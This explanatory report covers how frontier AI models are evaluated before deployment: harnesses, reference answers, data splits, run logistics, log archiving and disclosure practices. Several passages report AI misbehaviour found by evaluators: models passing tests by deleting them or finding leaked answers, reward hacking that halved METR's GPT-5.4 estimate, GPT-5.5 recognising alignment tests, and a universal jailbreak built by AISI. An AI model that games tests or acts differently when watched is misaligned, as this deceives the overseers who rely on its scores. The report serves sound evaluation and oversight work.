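# Pre-deployment evaluation suites for frontier AI models: running them, comparing the results with reference outputs, and handling uncertain references

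## What an evaluation suite is and what its results are compared with

A pre-deployment evaluation suite is a set of evaluations that a developer or an outside body runs on an artificial-intelligence model before its release, to inform the decision about releasing it. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text and increasingly operate other software. Each evaluation consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. For each item, the evaluators compare the model's output with a reference output, such as a listed answer or a program that checks the work, and turn the comparison into a score.

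*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", but notes that others often call it a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote the document for outside evaluators.

### Who runs a suite, and what rests on it

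Developers run suites on their own models, and the results help them decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards (the filters, monitors and blocks that keep users from harmful output). Buyers of AI systems also read the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation practice can inform.

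NIST also houses the American government's own evaluators, a small office that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the office versions with reduced or no safeguards so that it can examine capabilities hidden in the public product. Its findings inform voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of national-security risks and foreign competition. It is unclear how much of this outsiders can now check. The office, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center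 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

Private evaluators make up the rest of the field. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units of text in which they meter use of a model. In the past, private evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that stands to gain from deeper access, objects in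 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for risks that arise while a company is already using the model internally.

Both leading American developers have since moved some way towards it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes. The Associated Press points out that the companies can still limit what evaluators see, or do without them. Interpreting an outside evaluator's score therefore first requires knowing which model the evaluator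 had access to, and with what permissions.

### One item from prompt to stored score

For example, an item might ask how many ways dominoes can cover a board of 2 by 10 squares. The evaluation's author stores the question with the correct answer, 89.

The harness, which is the software around the model, puts the question into a prompt and adds an instruction to finish with a line beginning "Answer:". It attaches any tools the evaluator allows, such as a Python interpreter, and sends everything to the model under chosen settings. These include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, and reasoning effort, which is roughly how much working the model does before it answers. The model writes a few lines of code, the harness runs them and returns the result, and the model finishes with "Answer: 89". The grader for this item is a short rule that extracts whatever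 follows "Answer:", compares it with the stored 89, and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A reply of "eighty-nine" would get a 0 unless the rule's author had allowed for it. No such rule exists for an essay or a research plan, so the grader is a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores the output.

All this makes up one trial. The same model may answer differently on a second trial. This can happen even at temperature zero because of how a provider's servers batch requests. Evaluators therefore often run several trials per item and must then decide how to combine the results. If the model gets the dominoes right in two of five trials, its mean score is 0.4, it fails by majority vote, and it passes if one success is enough. Readers deciding whether to rely on the model need the mean or the majority vote, while the one-success rule is closer to what readers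 need if they are worried about an attacker with time to try again.

A run is one execution of the whole evaluation, including every item and every trial, under fixed settings. Evaluators usually do small test runs first to catch bugs. The log is the stored record of a run. The International Network asks evaluators to record the inputs, the outputs, the exchanges with tools and the LLM judge's transcripts, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. Without these, a stored score of 1 or 0 may be impossible to interpret a year later.

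The domino item resembles older evaluations, in which an evaluator asked a chatbot a question and judged the reply. Many items now ask the model to act as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools, and the harness matters much more for these items. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions. A model may finish a long task in that harness but never finish it in a simpler one. An agent's final output is also a poorer summary of what happened. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, described to the Associated Press an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only the full list of steps would reveal.

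### The kinds of reference output

Findeis's Cambridge dissertation, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), divides evaluations into conventional and feedback-based ones. In a conventional evaluation, a program compares the model's output with a reference solution. In a feedback-based evaluation, people or AI annotators see two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one. In practice, evaluators use more kinds of reference than this division suggests, and a match means something different for each kind.

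An answer key lists the answer that counts as correct for each item, like the 89 above, though some keys contain errors. A match shows that the model produced the listed answer, but little about how. Blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. The item may also have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found the answer online during the run. Evaluators call both contamination.

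The usual reference for a programming task is a set of executable tests. For example, the task might be to repair a function that sorts dates incorrectly, and the tests might run the repaired function on thirty lists and check the results. A pass shows that the program behaved as required on those thirty lists. It can mislead because models sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the work, by deleting the failing test or finding the solution in a file left in the environment. A failure can also mislead, because a correct repair fails if it lacks a detail that the tests require but the task description never mentioned.

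*Expert-written work* is used as the reference when a task has no single right answer. For example, a lawyer writes a memorandum on a contract dispute, the model writes one from the same papers, and a grader who does not know which is which judges whether the model's is as good. A favourable verdict shows only that this grader found the model's work at least equal to one professional's, and that professional may have been hurried or mediocre. Graders also tend to favour certain outputs for reasons unrelated to quality. Findeis lists length, position and style among the biases researchers have observed in such comparisons. If the grader instead scores how closely the model's text matches the expert's, a good memorandum that takes a different approach loses marks.

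A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria. For a plan to find out why a laboratory culture died, it might award one point for naming contamination as a possible cause and another for proposing a control sample. A high score shows that the output meets the criteria as the grader interpreted them, but even a plan that earns every point can contain a serious mistake that the rubric's author did not foresee. An LLM judge often applies the rubric, so the International Network advises evaluators to check the judge against human graders on a representative sample.

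Some references are distributions of human ratings. If twelve of twenty people find a reply insulting, the reference is that twelve-to-eight split, and the evaluator checks how closely the model's ratings reproduce it. A match shows that the model predicts this group of raters, but other raters might have split differently. A split may also come from an unclear question as easily as from a real difference of opinion.

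One evaluation can use more than one kind of reference. For example, DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISSI. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. According to FedScoop's article *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's staff report that roughly 30 models were about 50% accurate in general and the best was 67% accurate. They also compared the models' assessments of how dangerous each question is with experts' severity ratings and found large differences. Accuracy is measured against correct answers, but the only reference for severity is expert opinion, so a model that differs from the experts may be mistaken or may merely disagree.

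Finally, evaluators can compare a new model's outputs with the recorded outputs of an earlier one. For example, a developer might store the old model's replies to a thousand customer questions and check whether the new model's replies differ. Matching replies show only that the behavior has not changed, because both models may make the same mistake. A difference may be a fault or an improvement, and somebody has to read both replies or consult another reference to find out which.

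The choice among these depends partly on cost, which favours whatever a machine can score. The International Network warns that automating grading can lead evaluators to measure a convenient proxy instead of what they care about. Human preferences cover writing assistance and other work that an answer key cannot capture, but they do not explain why one output was preferred, and Findeis found their quality poor on some hard material, such as long factual, mathematical or programming answers.

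### What a score can support

Even when the reference is sound, a score supports only some claims. OpenAI sorts evaluators' claims into three kinds, each of which needs its own set-up.

- *Capability under strong elicitation*: the model can complete tasks of a certain type when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance. Elicitation is the adjusting of prompts, tools and budget to that end.
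- *Controlled comparison*: one model outperforms another when tasks, scoring and budget are the same for both, in a shared harness or in a fixed set of harnesses that the evaluators chose beforehand.
- *Safeguard performance*: the model's protections hold against a given kind of attacker. The test has to use the strongest attack that such an attacker could credibly mount.

Suppose two models attempt 100 simulated network intrusions in the same plain harness, with 10 million tokens for each attempt, and model A completes 40 while model B completes 30. Chance aside, this is good evidence for a controlled comparison but poor evidence of the most A can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A's 40 completions are therefore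 a lower bound on its capability. They may also understate the practical danger, because a success rate that looks low can still matter if an attacker can make many attempts.

The score of 40 also doesn't measure how strong A's safeguards are. If the evaluators tested a version without safeguards, the safeguards had no effect on the result. If the safeguards were on, A may have refused a dozen intrusions that it could have carried out, in which case the score understates its capability. Even then, the evaluation didn't test the safeguards, because nobody tried to get around the refusals. Such a test takes much more work. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that bypasses safeguards across many requests, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a harness that reinserted the pattern at every turn.

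The evaluators could instead tune a separate harness for each model. They might then get scores of 70 and 55, which would be much better estimates of what each model can do, but they couldn't tell how much of the 15-point gap came from the models and how much from the tuning. OpenAI wants such results labelled as comparisons between systems.

OpenAI has a stake in this advice because it is telling outsiders how to test its own products and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. But its incentives are mixed. Strong elicitation raises scores, which OpenAI would welcome in a public ranking but not on a test of dangerous abilities. The International Network takes a similar position from the evaluators' side. It says grading should always be the same for all models, while how uniform the prompts and settings are should depend on the purpose. OpenAI leaves open how to test propensities,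 meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Three ways for a score to be off

Suppose the log shows a 0 for the domino item. The model may have failed by chance on this trial and would succeed on most others. The harness may have cut off the reply before the line with the answer. Or the item's author may have miscounted and stored 55 as the reference, which is the number for a board of 2 by 9. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

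Chance can raise or lower a score. Results vary between trials, and they also depend on which items were selected, since another set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different result. More trials reduce the variation between trials, and more items reduce both effects.

Repeating an evaluation with a faulty set-up only reproduces the fault. Providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state, for instance with its internal numbers rounded too coarsely or with prompts in the wrong format, and a summary score may not reveal this. The International Network therefore suggests comparing results on a few items with the developer's published figures before the main run. Refusals and missing files lower scores, and contamination raises them. Results are harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high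 scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its deployment. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it took the situation for an alignment evaluation, compared with none of the control samples. OpenAI, which reports the result, treats the behaviour as reassuring but the signs of recognition as a reason to interpret it cautiously.

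Repeating a run does not fix a faulty reference either, and the fault affects some models more than others. A wrong key most penalizes the model that most often finds the right answer, and it rewards one that shares the author's mistake. If the log is complete, the evaluators can correct the key and rescore the stored outputs without another run, but they cannot do this when the harness has cut the outputs short. This difference in remedy is a good reason to separate wrong reference answers from missing files, which OpenAI groups together as "broken problems". On contested items, where qualified people still disagree after careful review, there may be no correct key.

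Some errors can come from either the set-up or the reference. In reward hacking, for example, a model earns credit through a shortcut, which may exist because the environment contained the answer or because the tests accepted solutions they should have rejected. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR disallowed them.

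## How guidance documents and published reports describe the staging of a run

METR's reviewers discovered GPT-5.4's reward hacking only when they checked its successes after the run. By then, evaluators have made most of the decisions that shape a score, such as what to claim, which items to use, how to tune the prompts and what to do when a request fails. Two guidance documents go through these decisions in order. NIST released the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued the second, which builds partly on the NIST draft, in July 2026.

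In July the International Network was still citing the January draft, and no final version seems to have replaced it since. A final version may have a different number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, is numbered SP 2400-801 rather than given a number in the AI 800 series.

Both documents are voluntary advice that draws largely on their authors' experience of running evaluations. They are good evidence of what experienced evaluators consider sound practice, but only published reports can show whether anyone follows it. The International Network's advice covers only existing evaluations with automatic grading. It leaves out safeguard tests and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. NIST's draft covers agents and the analysis of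 results.

### From the claim to the items

Evaluators begin by writing down the claim that the scores should support. The claim needs to be specific enough that people can agree on whether a given item belongs to it. "The model can find the mistake in a written laboratory protocol" meets this standard, while "The model knows biology" is too vague to test. The International Network also asks evaluators to state what the claim leaves out and to measure the parts of an ability separately, since a model may fail a protocol question because it can't read the accompanying figure rather than because it lacks knowledge of the biology.

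The claim determines which statistic matters. Average accuracy suits a claim about ordinary use. For high-stakes risks, evaluators may care more about the model's best or worst behaviour. NIST's draft makes this point, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the agency to develop it further.

The developer also has to state which version of the model the claim covers. OpenEvals' *What is model evaluation about?* explains that developers evaluate checkpoints, which are saved states of a model still in training, and then the final model. A developer that reports a checkpoint's score for the released model assumes that the remaining training changed nothing important.

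The protocol comes next and fixes the items, prompts, settings and scoring. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister the work, which means documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting to set up access to the model. This stops evaluators from choosing a convenient threshold afterwards. If they decide beforehand that 50% on the protocol questions would be a cause for concern, they can't raise the threshold to 60% when the model scores 55%. Preregistration is a little harder for elicitation, since nobody knows in advance which prompt will work best, but evaluators can still commit to how many prompts they will try and how they will choose among them.

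Most outside evaluators then look for suitable items in public benchmarks. The International Network advises them to read some of the items instead of trusting the benchmark's description, and to check the difficulty. If every model scores 97%, the benchmark no longer shows which models are better. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time.

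Evaluators also need to know whether the model saw the items in training. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language cybersecurity blog, reports that the draft recommends canary strings for this. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files. Failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, because somebody may have copied them to a website without the string.

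### Splitting the items

Elicitation involves trying many prompts and settings, and evaluators must not try them on the items that produce the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves;
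- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts, settings and tools;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators don't look at until the tuning is over.

Tuning prompts on the final items inflates a model's score. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. Chance alone spreads the 20 scores around 60% with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 69% even though it is no better than the others. On fresh items it will score about 60%. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because all the prompts face the same hard items, so their scores rise and fall together. But it grows with the number of prompts, which gives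 a model that gets more tuning than its rival an unfair advantage.

The evaluation set offers this protection only once. If evaluators revise the prompts after a disappointing final score and run the evaluation set again, they are using it as a second tuning set.

The split makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 500 items might be divided into 5 for exploration, 375 for tuning and 120 for the final score. If the items are a random sample of a wider population, the standard error on 120 items for a model with 60% accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120), or 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 51% to 69%. Using all 500 items would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points. With a benchmark of 100 items, the final set might contain only 20, and the interval would extend more than 20 points in each direction.

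It seems odd to use three-quarters of the items for tuning when keeping more of them for the final score would make it more precise. The International Network acknowledges in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With 5,000 items, evaluators could tune on 300 and keep nearly all the rest for the final score, which would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. With a small benchmark, either the tuning or the final score will suffer from having too few items.

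The exploratory set is too small for comparing results with the developer's published scores, which is one of the uses the International Network gives it. Five items can reveal a total breakdown but little else. A model whose accuracy has dropped from 90% to 75% because of a provider's faulty set-up will still answer at least four of five items correctly 63% of the time. The tuning set would be much better for this check.

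### Executing a large run

Before the full run, evaluators alternate between small debugging runs and somewhat larger validation runs until the set-up works. The International Network recommends that they label each log with its purpose, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for a result. It also recommends using established software over writing code from scratch, and names Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Such frameworks send the requests, handle errors and record the results.

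Error handling matters because the workload is large. Suppose an evaluation has 2,000 items with five trials each. At two minutes per trial, running all 10,000 one after another would take two weeks. The harness therefore sends requests in parallel, and with 50 trials at a time the run takes less than seven hours.

Providers, however, limit how many requests or tokens a customer may use per minute. If each trial takes 20,000 tokens, 50 parallel trials use 500,000 tokens a minute. With a limit of 300,000, the run will take at least eleven hours no matter how many requests the harness sends at once. When the harness exceeds the limit, the provider returns an error, and the harness has to wait and retry. A well-written harness waits longer after each rejection and adds a random delay so that the rejected requests don't all return at once.

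Testing agents takes more setup. Evaluators usually give each trial its own sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent can run code without affecting anything else. A fresh sandbox also prevents the agent from finding files left by an earlier attempt. Evaluators decide separately whether to allow internet access, and Smith reports that NIST considers this choice particularly consequential because the agent may look up the answers. Isolation also matters because an agent may attack real systems. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that rogue agents had breached companies weeks before the White House finalised its testing framework in August.

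Evaluators also set a budget for each trial, since an agent could otherwise work indefinitely. DCOD gives an example of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output combined. The weighting presumably reflects the higher price of output tokens. A common budget keeps one system from beating another merely by using more computing power, but AISI's network tests showed that a low budget can hide much of what a model can do.

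If the connection drops or the provider's server is overloaded, the model has not answered, so the harness should retry the call. If the model answers incorrectly, the harness must record the failure and move on, because retrying until the answer is right would make the score measure whether the model ever succeeds. A refusal is a genuine output, but evaluators should count refusals separately so that readers don't mistake them for inability. An agent that exhausts its budget has failed at that budget, which is a legitimate result if the claim specified the budget.

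Timeouts are harder to classify because the provider may have been slow, or the model may have spent a long time on a difficult item. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 trials time out even after retries, and the model is right in 60% of the others. Counting the timeouts as wrong gives a score of 58.2%, while leaving them out gives 60%. The second figure is fair only if timeouts occur at random, and they tend to occur on the longest items. If the model would have solved 20% of the missing trials, its real accuracy is 58.8%. Even these small differences can affect comparisons, since a rival model on a faster server might have no timeouts, and developers sometimes advertise leads of one or two points. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by specifying in the protocol how timeouts are scored and publishing the number of failed calls.

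Large runs also crash, but if the harness saves each trial as it finishes, evaluators can resume with only the missing ones. They should first confirm that the provider hasn't updated the model, because an update would mix the results of two models in one run. An agent's interrupted trial has to start again in a clean sandbox, since the old sandbox contains half-finished work.

### Grading, checking and reporting

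Grading can take place during the run or afterwards from the stored outputs. Evaluators then read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. The International Network directs them particularly to failed and anomalous ones. This is a sensible use of limited time, but evaluators who read mostly failures will find the missing files and cut-off replies that lowered the score and overlook the cheating that raised it. The International Network also suggests using automatic scanners to search all the transcripts for cheating, and NIST's evaluators built such a tool to go through their past evaluations.

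When evaluators find a fault, they document it and decide whether to repeat the affected part of the run. The cause of the fault should determine what they repeat. If a file was missing for 12 items, they should repeat every trial of those items, including any that passed, for every model they are comparing. If they repeat only the failed trials, the model also gets another attempt at trials it failed by chance, and its score can rise but not fall.

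In its draft report, NIST wants evaluators to give standard errors or confidence intervals and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. It also suggests publishing results for individual items and, as an emerging practice, the transcripts. The Princeton University researchers support this but object to how the draft treats repeated trials. NIST presents the number of trials as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty, whereas the researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement. Two agents may each succeed 70% of the time, but one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A company could assign the first agent's weak tasks to people but couldn't do the same for the second, and a single trial per task can't distinguish the two. This is a strong argument for repeating trials when testing agents that will work unsupervised. It is weaker for a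 test of broad knowledge on a fixed budget, where adding items may be more useful than repeating them.

### Who holds the reference answers

These precautions don't help if the model has already seen the answers. Evaluators can keep the test items private, but then everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, is an attempt to give that job to a neutral public body. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit their models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores, so developers never receive the test data.

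This arrangement protects test questions better than only keeping them off the internet. When an outside evaluator queries a commercial model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, even if not the answers. AITE instead asks the developer to hand over the model, which requires the developer to trust the recipient. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified government material. However, the road map lists security sufficient for such data among the aims for the finished programme, so a cautious data provider may want to ask how much of that security is already in place.

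NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the programme's evaluation period. The programme is still very small, and its first three tests all involve images. They measure performance on narrow scientific and practical tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the programme as focused on safety. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, there are 641 trials on recognising the state of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking genetic variants, and 3,000 on spotting public-safety emergencies in video frames.

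NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists one model, under the name "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genetic test was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.549 to 0.572. The metric gives equal weight to the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. If it is their mean, as its name suggests, random guessing would get 0.5, and the example model did reliably worse. The model may misread the images in some consistent way, or the prompt or the answer key may reverse some of the answers. An outsider could settle the matter by looking at a few dozen items, but the items are secret. The secrecy protects them from contamination but also keeps outsiders from finding errors in the answer key.

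Private companies also hold references. Scale AI does not publish the questions in DualChem, its chemistry benchmark. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never seen, because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale AI is a vendor that holds the answers and also publishes models' scores. Readers may find its partnership with the government's evaluators reassuring, but they cannot independently check the answer key.

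### What developers' reports disclose

The best evidence on how far practice matches the guidance concerns chemical and biological risks. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting such evaluations. STREAM's criteria follow the stages of a run fairly closely. They cover, for example, what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which model version the developer tested, how it elicited performance, how many runs it did, and how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

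For most evaluations, two of the authors independently judged each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and all three then settled disagreements in a meeting. Only one author made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The authors sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The reports came out before the STREAM standard did. The authors had helped to write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that developers need it, but they published their reasons for each judgement so that others can check them.

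Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report, another 8 were at best partially satisfied, and 7 were not met by any report. These totals overstate how well each developer did, because they combine the best parts of all three reports. The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Claude report did no better than 11 of 23 on any evaluation, and the Gemini report no better than 5 of 19.

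An omission can change what a reader concludes. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI gave o3 a version in which the model picks one correct option, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the easier version, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, but OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier version might be unable to show a difference.

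Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not how close the model was to human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that the experts answered the harder version of the virology test and the model answered the easier one, so that comparison makes the model look better relative to the experts than it is.

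All the reports lacked, among other things, example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers can't tell whether they test recall of facts or the ability to plan. There may be good reasons to withhold some of this, since an example could help an attacker or leak into training data, and elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can publish a single example with the dangerous words blacked out, and can show the full elicitation details to an independent party that vouches for them publicly.

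The study covers only three reports, which the authors chose because they were among the most detailed of their time. Less forthcoming companies would probably have scored lower. But the authors' impression is that reports have become fuller over time, and some recent disclosures go beyond benchmark scores. OpenAI, for example, published how often GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising Apollo Research's test. There is less to compare for the American government's tests. The Commerce Department announced a renegotiated deal in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Defense One reports, but the office that does the work has since stopped publishing its research.

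Reed and colleagues could score only what developers wrote down. A missing detail may mean that the developer skipped a step or that it did the work but did not report it. OpenAI, for example, sets indicative thresholds in advance for internal use, but its report on o3 did not state which results would have changed its conclusion. Even a complete description is only the developer's own account of a run that few outsiders saw.

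## What is archived, and what re-reading the archives has shown

If evaluators archive the log of a run, other people can check their account of it, and the evaluators can rescore the outputs after correcting an answer key or a grader. If they keep only the pass/fail scores, they have to pay for another run to rescore, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.

### What a log has to hold

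In its guidance, the International Network asks for most of the material that such checks need. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, add the grader's input, rubric and decision, because LLM judges can be erratic, matching rules can be brittle, and the right answer to an item can change over time. For the same reasons, the log should identify the version of the reference.

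| Kept in the log | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|
| Complete input, including hidden instructions | Whether the model received the whole task, and whether two models received the same one |
| Output before any trimming | Whether a corrected grader would score it differently |
| Tool calls and the tools' replies | Whether an agent did the work or found the answer, and whether a missing program stopped it |
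| Grader's input, rubric and decision | Whether the grader saw the full answer and applied the criteria properly |
| Version of the reference | Which scores to revise after a correction to the answer key |
| Model version and provider | Whether a change in scores could come from an update or a different host |
| Settings and budget | Whether a repeat run should give identical answers, and whether a limit cut the model short |
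| Commit (the exact saved version) of the evaluation code | Which prompt template and scoring rule produced the score |
| Purpose of the run | Whether the score is a result or a by-product of debugging |

An agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider, so evaluators may struggle to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Tool replies can also matter a great deal, though they are easy to dismiss as clutter. In AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed agents a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which they could have inferred that they were being tested. Researchers noticed this only later, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

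### A common format for results

Different harnesses store their logs in incompatible formats, and many scores survive only in papers and on leaderboards. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format and have started a public collection of results in it. Each record describes one run of one model and has five blocks:

- the source: who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or from a publication;
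- the model: its name and the online platform or local software that served it;
- the configuration: temperature, token limits and similar settings;
- the results: each score with its range, its uncertainty and whether a lower number is better;
- the items: an optional link to a separate file with the individual prompts and outputs.

The results block has to define each measure because one name can cover several. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts a text. To calculate it, evaluators divide the model's total loss by the length of the text, in tokens or words, and raise *e* to the power of the result. The same predictions by Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, so a reader who saw the two figures in different papers might wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

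The separate file has one line per item, with the prompt, the output, the reference and the score. For agents, it also holds the sequence of messages and tool calls. Each line includes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the prompt and the reference, so that readers can match items between archives that number them differently. The main record stores a checksum of the whole file so that readers can detect later changes.

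Contributors cannot edit a record once the collection has accepted it, because edits would undermine analyses that rely on it. They correct a mistake by adding a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a reason. Batzner and colleagues describe these procedures as a proposal, since nobody had yet disputed a contribution.

The collection can also hold conflicting results for the same model and test. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in one evaluation harness and 48.8 in another. The collection includes both as valid results and labels each with its harness. This is sensible for an archive, but users still have to decide which score suits their purpose.

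### What the collection reveals about reporting

By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is probably too high, because the list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and includes Gemini 2.5 Pro twice under slightly different spellings.

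The platform that served the model is unknown or missing in 98% of the rows. However, 71% of the rows come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, so the figure mostly reflects what papers leave out. The researchers may well have the information in their own files. When Batzner and colleagues give all 31 formats equal weight, the platform appears in 27% of rows and the temperature in 23%, so a reader still usually can't tell how to repeat the evaluation.

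*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used records from the same collection and merged different names for the same model. Of roughly 102,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings that the paper considers the minimum for reproducing a score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Such cases are too rare to give an error rate for the rest, but they are a good reason not to treat a score from a single party as settled.

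### Comparing archived scores with new ones

Item-level records allow a much closer check. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, publishes these records. Batzner and colleagues reran three older, small models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks, for a total of 42 model-benchmark pairs, and compared the new scores with the official ones item by item.

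Three of the 42 comparisons failed completely, all on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product. Both archives held 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but no item had the same text in both. HELM combines two product tables and samples rows from the result with a fixed random seed, which should select the same rows every time. A newer version of pandas, a software library for handling tables, orders the combined rows differently, so the same seed selects different products. The researchers confirmed this by running HELM with the older version of pandas. If they had matched items by ID number, they would have compared answers to unrelated questions without any warning.

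In the official records, Pythia scored zero on every item of a simple reasoning test because its answers were empty. In the new run, the same model wrote answers and scored low, but above zero. HELM's more detailed files showed that every answer in the official run began with a line break. The harness was set to stop at the first line break, so it trimmed each answer to nothing before grading it. The archived zeros were caused by this set-up and are weak evidence of how well Pythia reasons.

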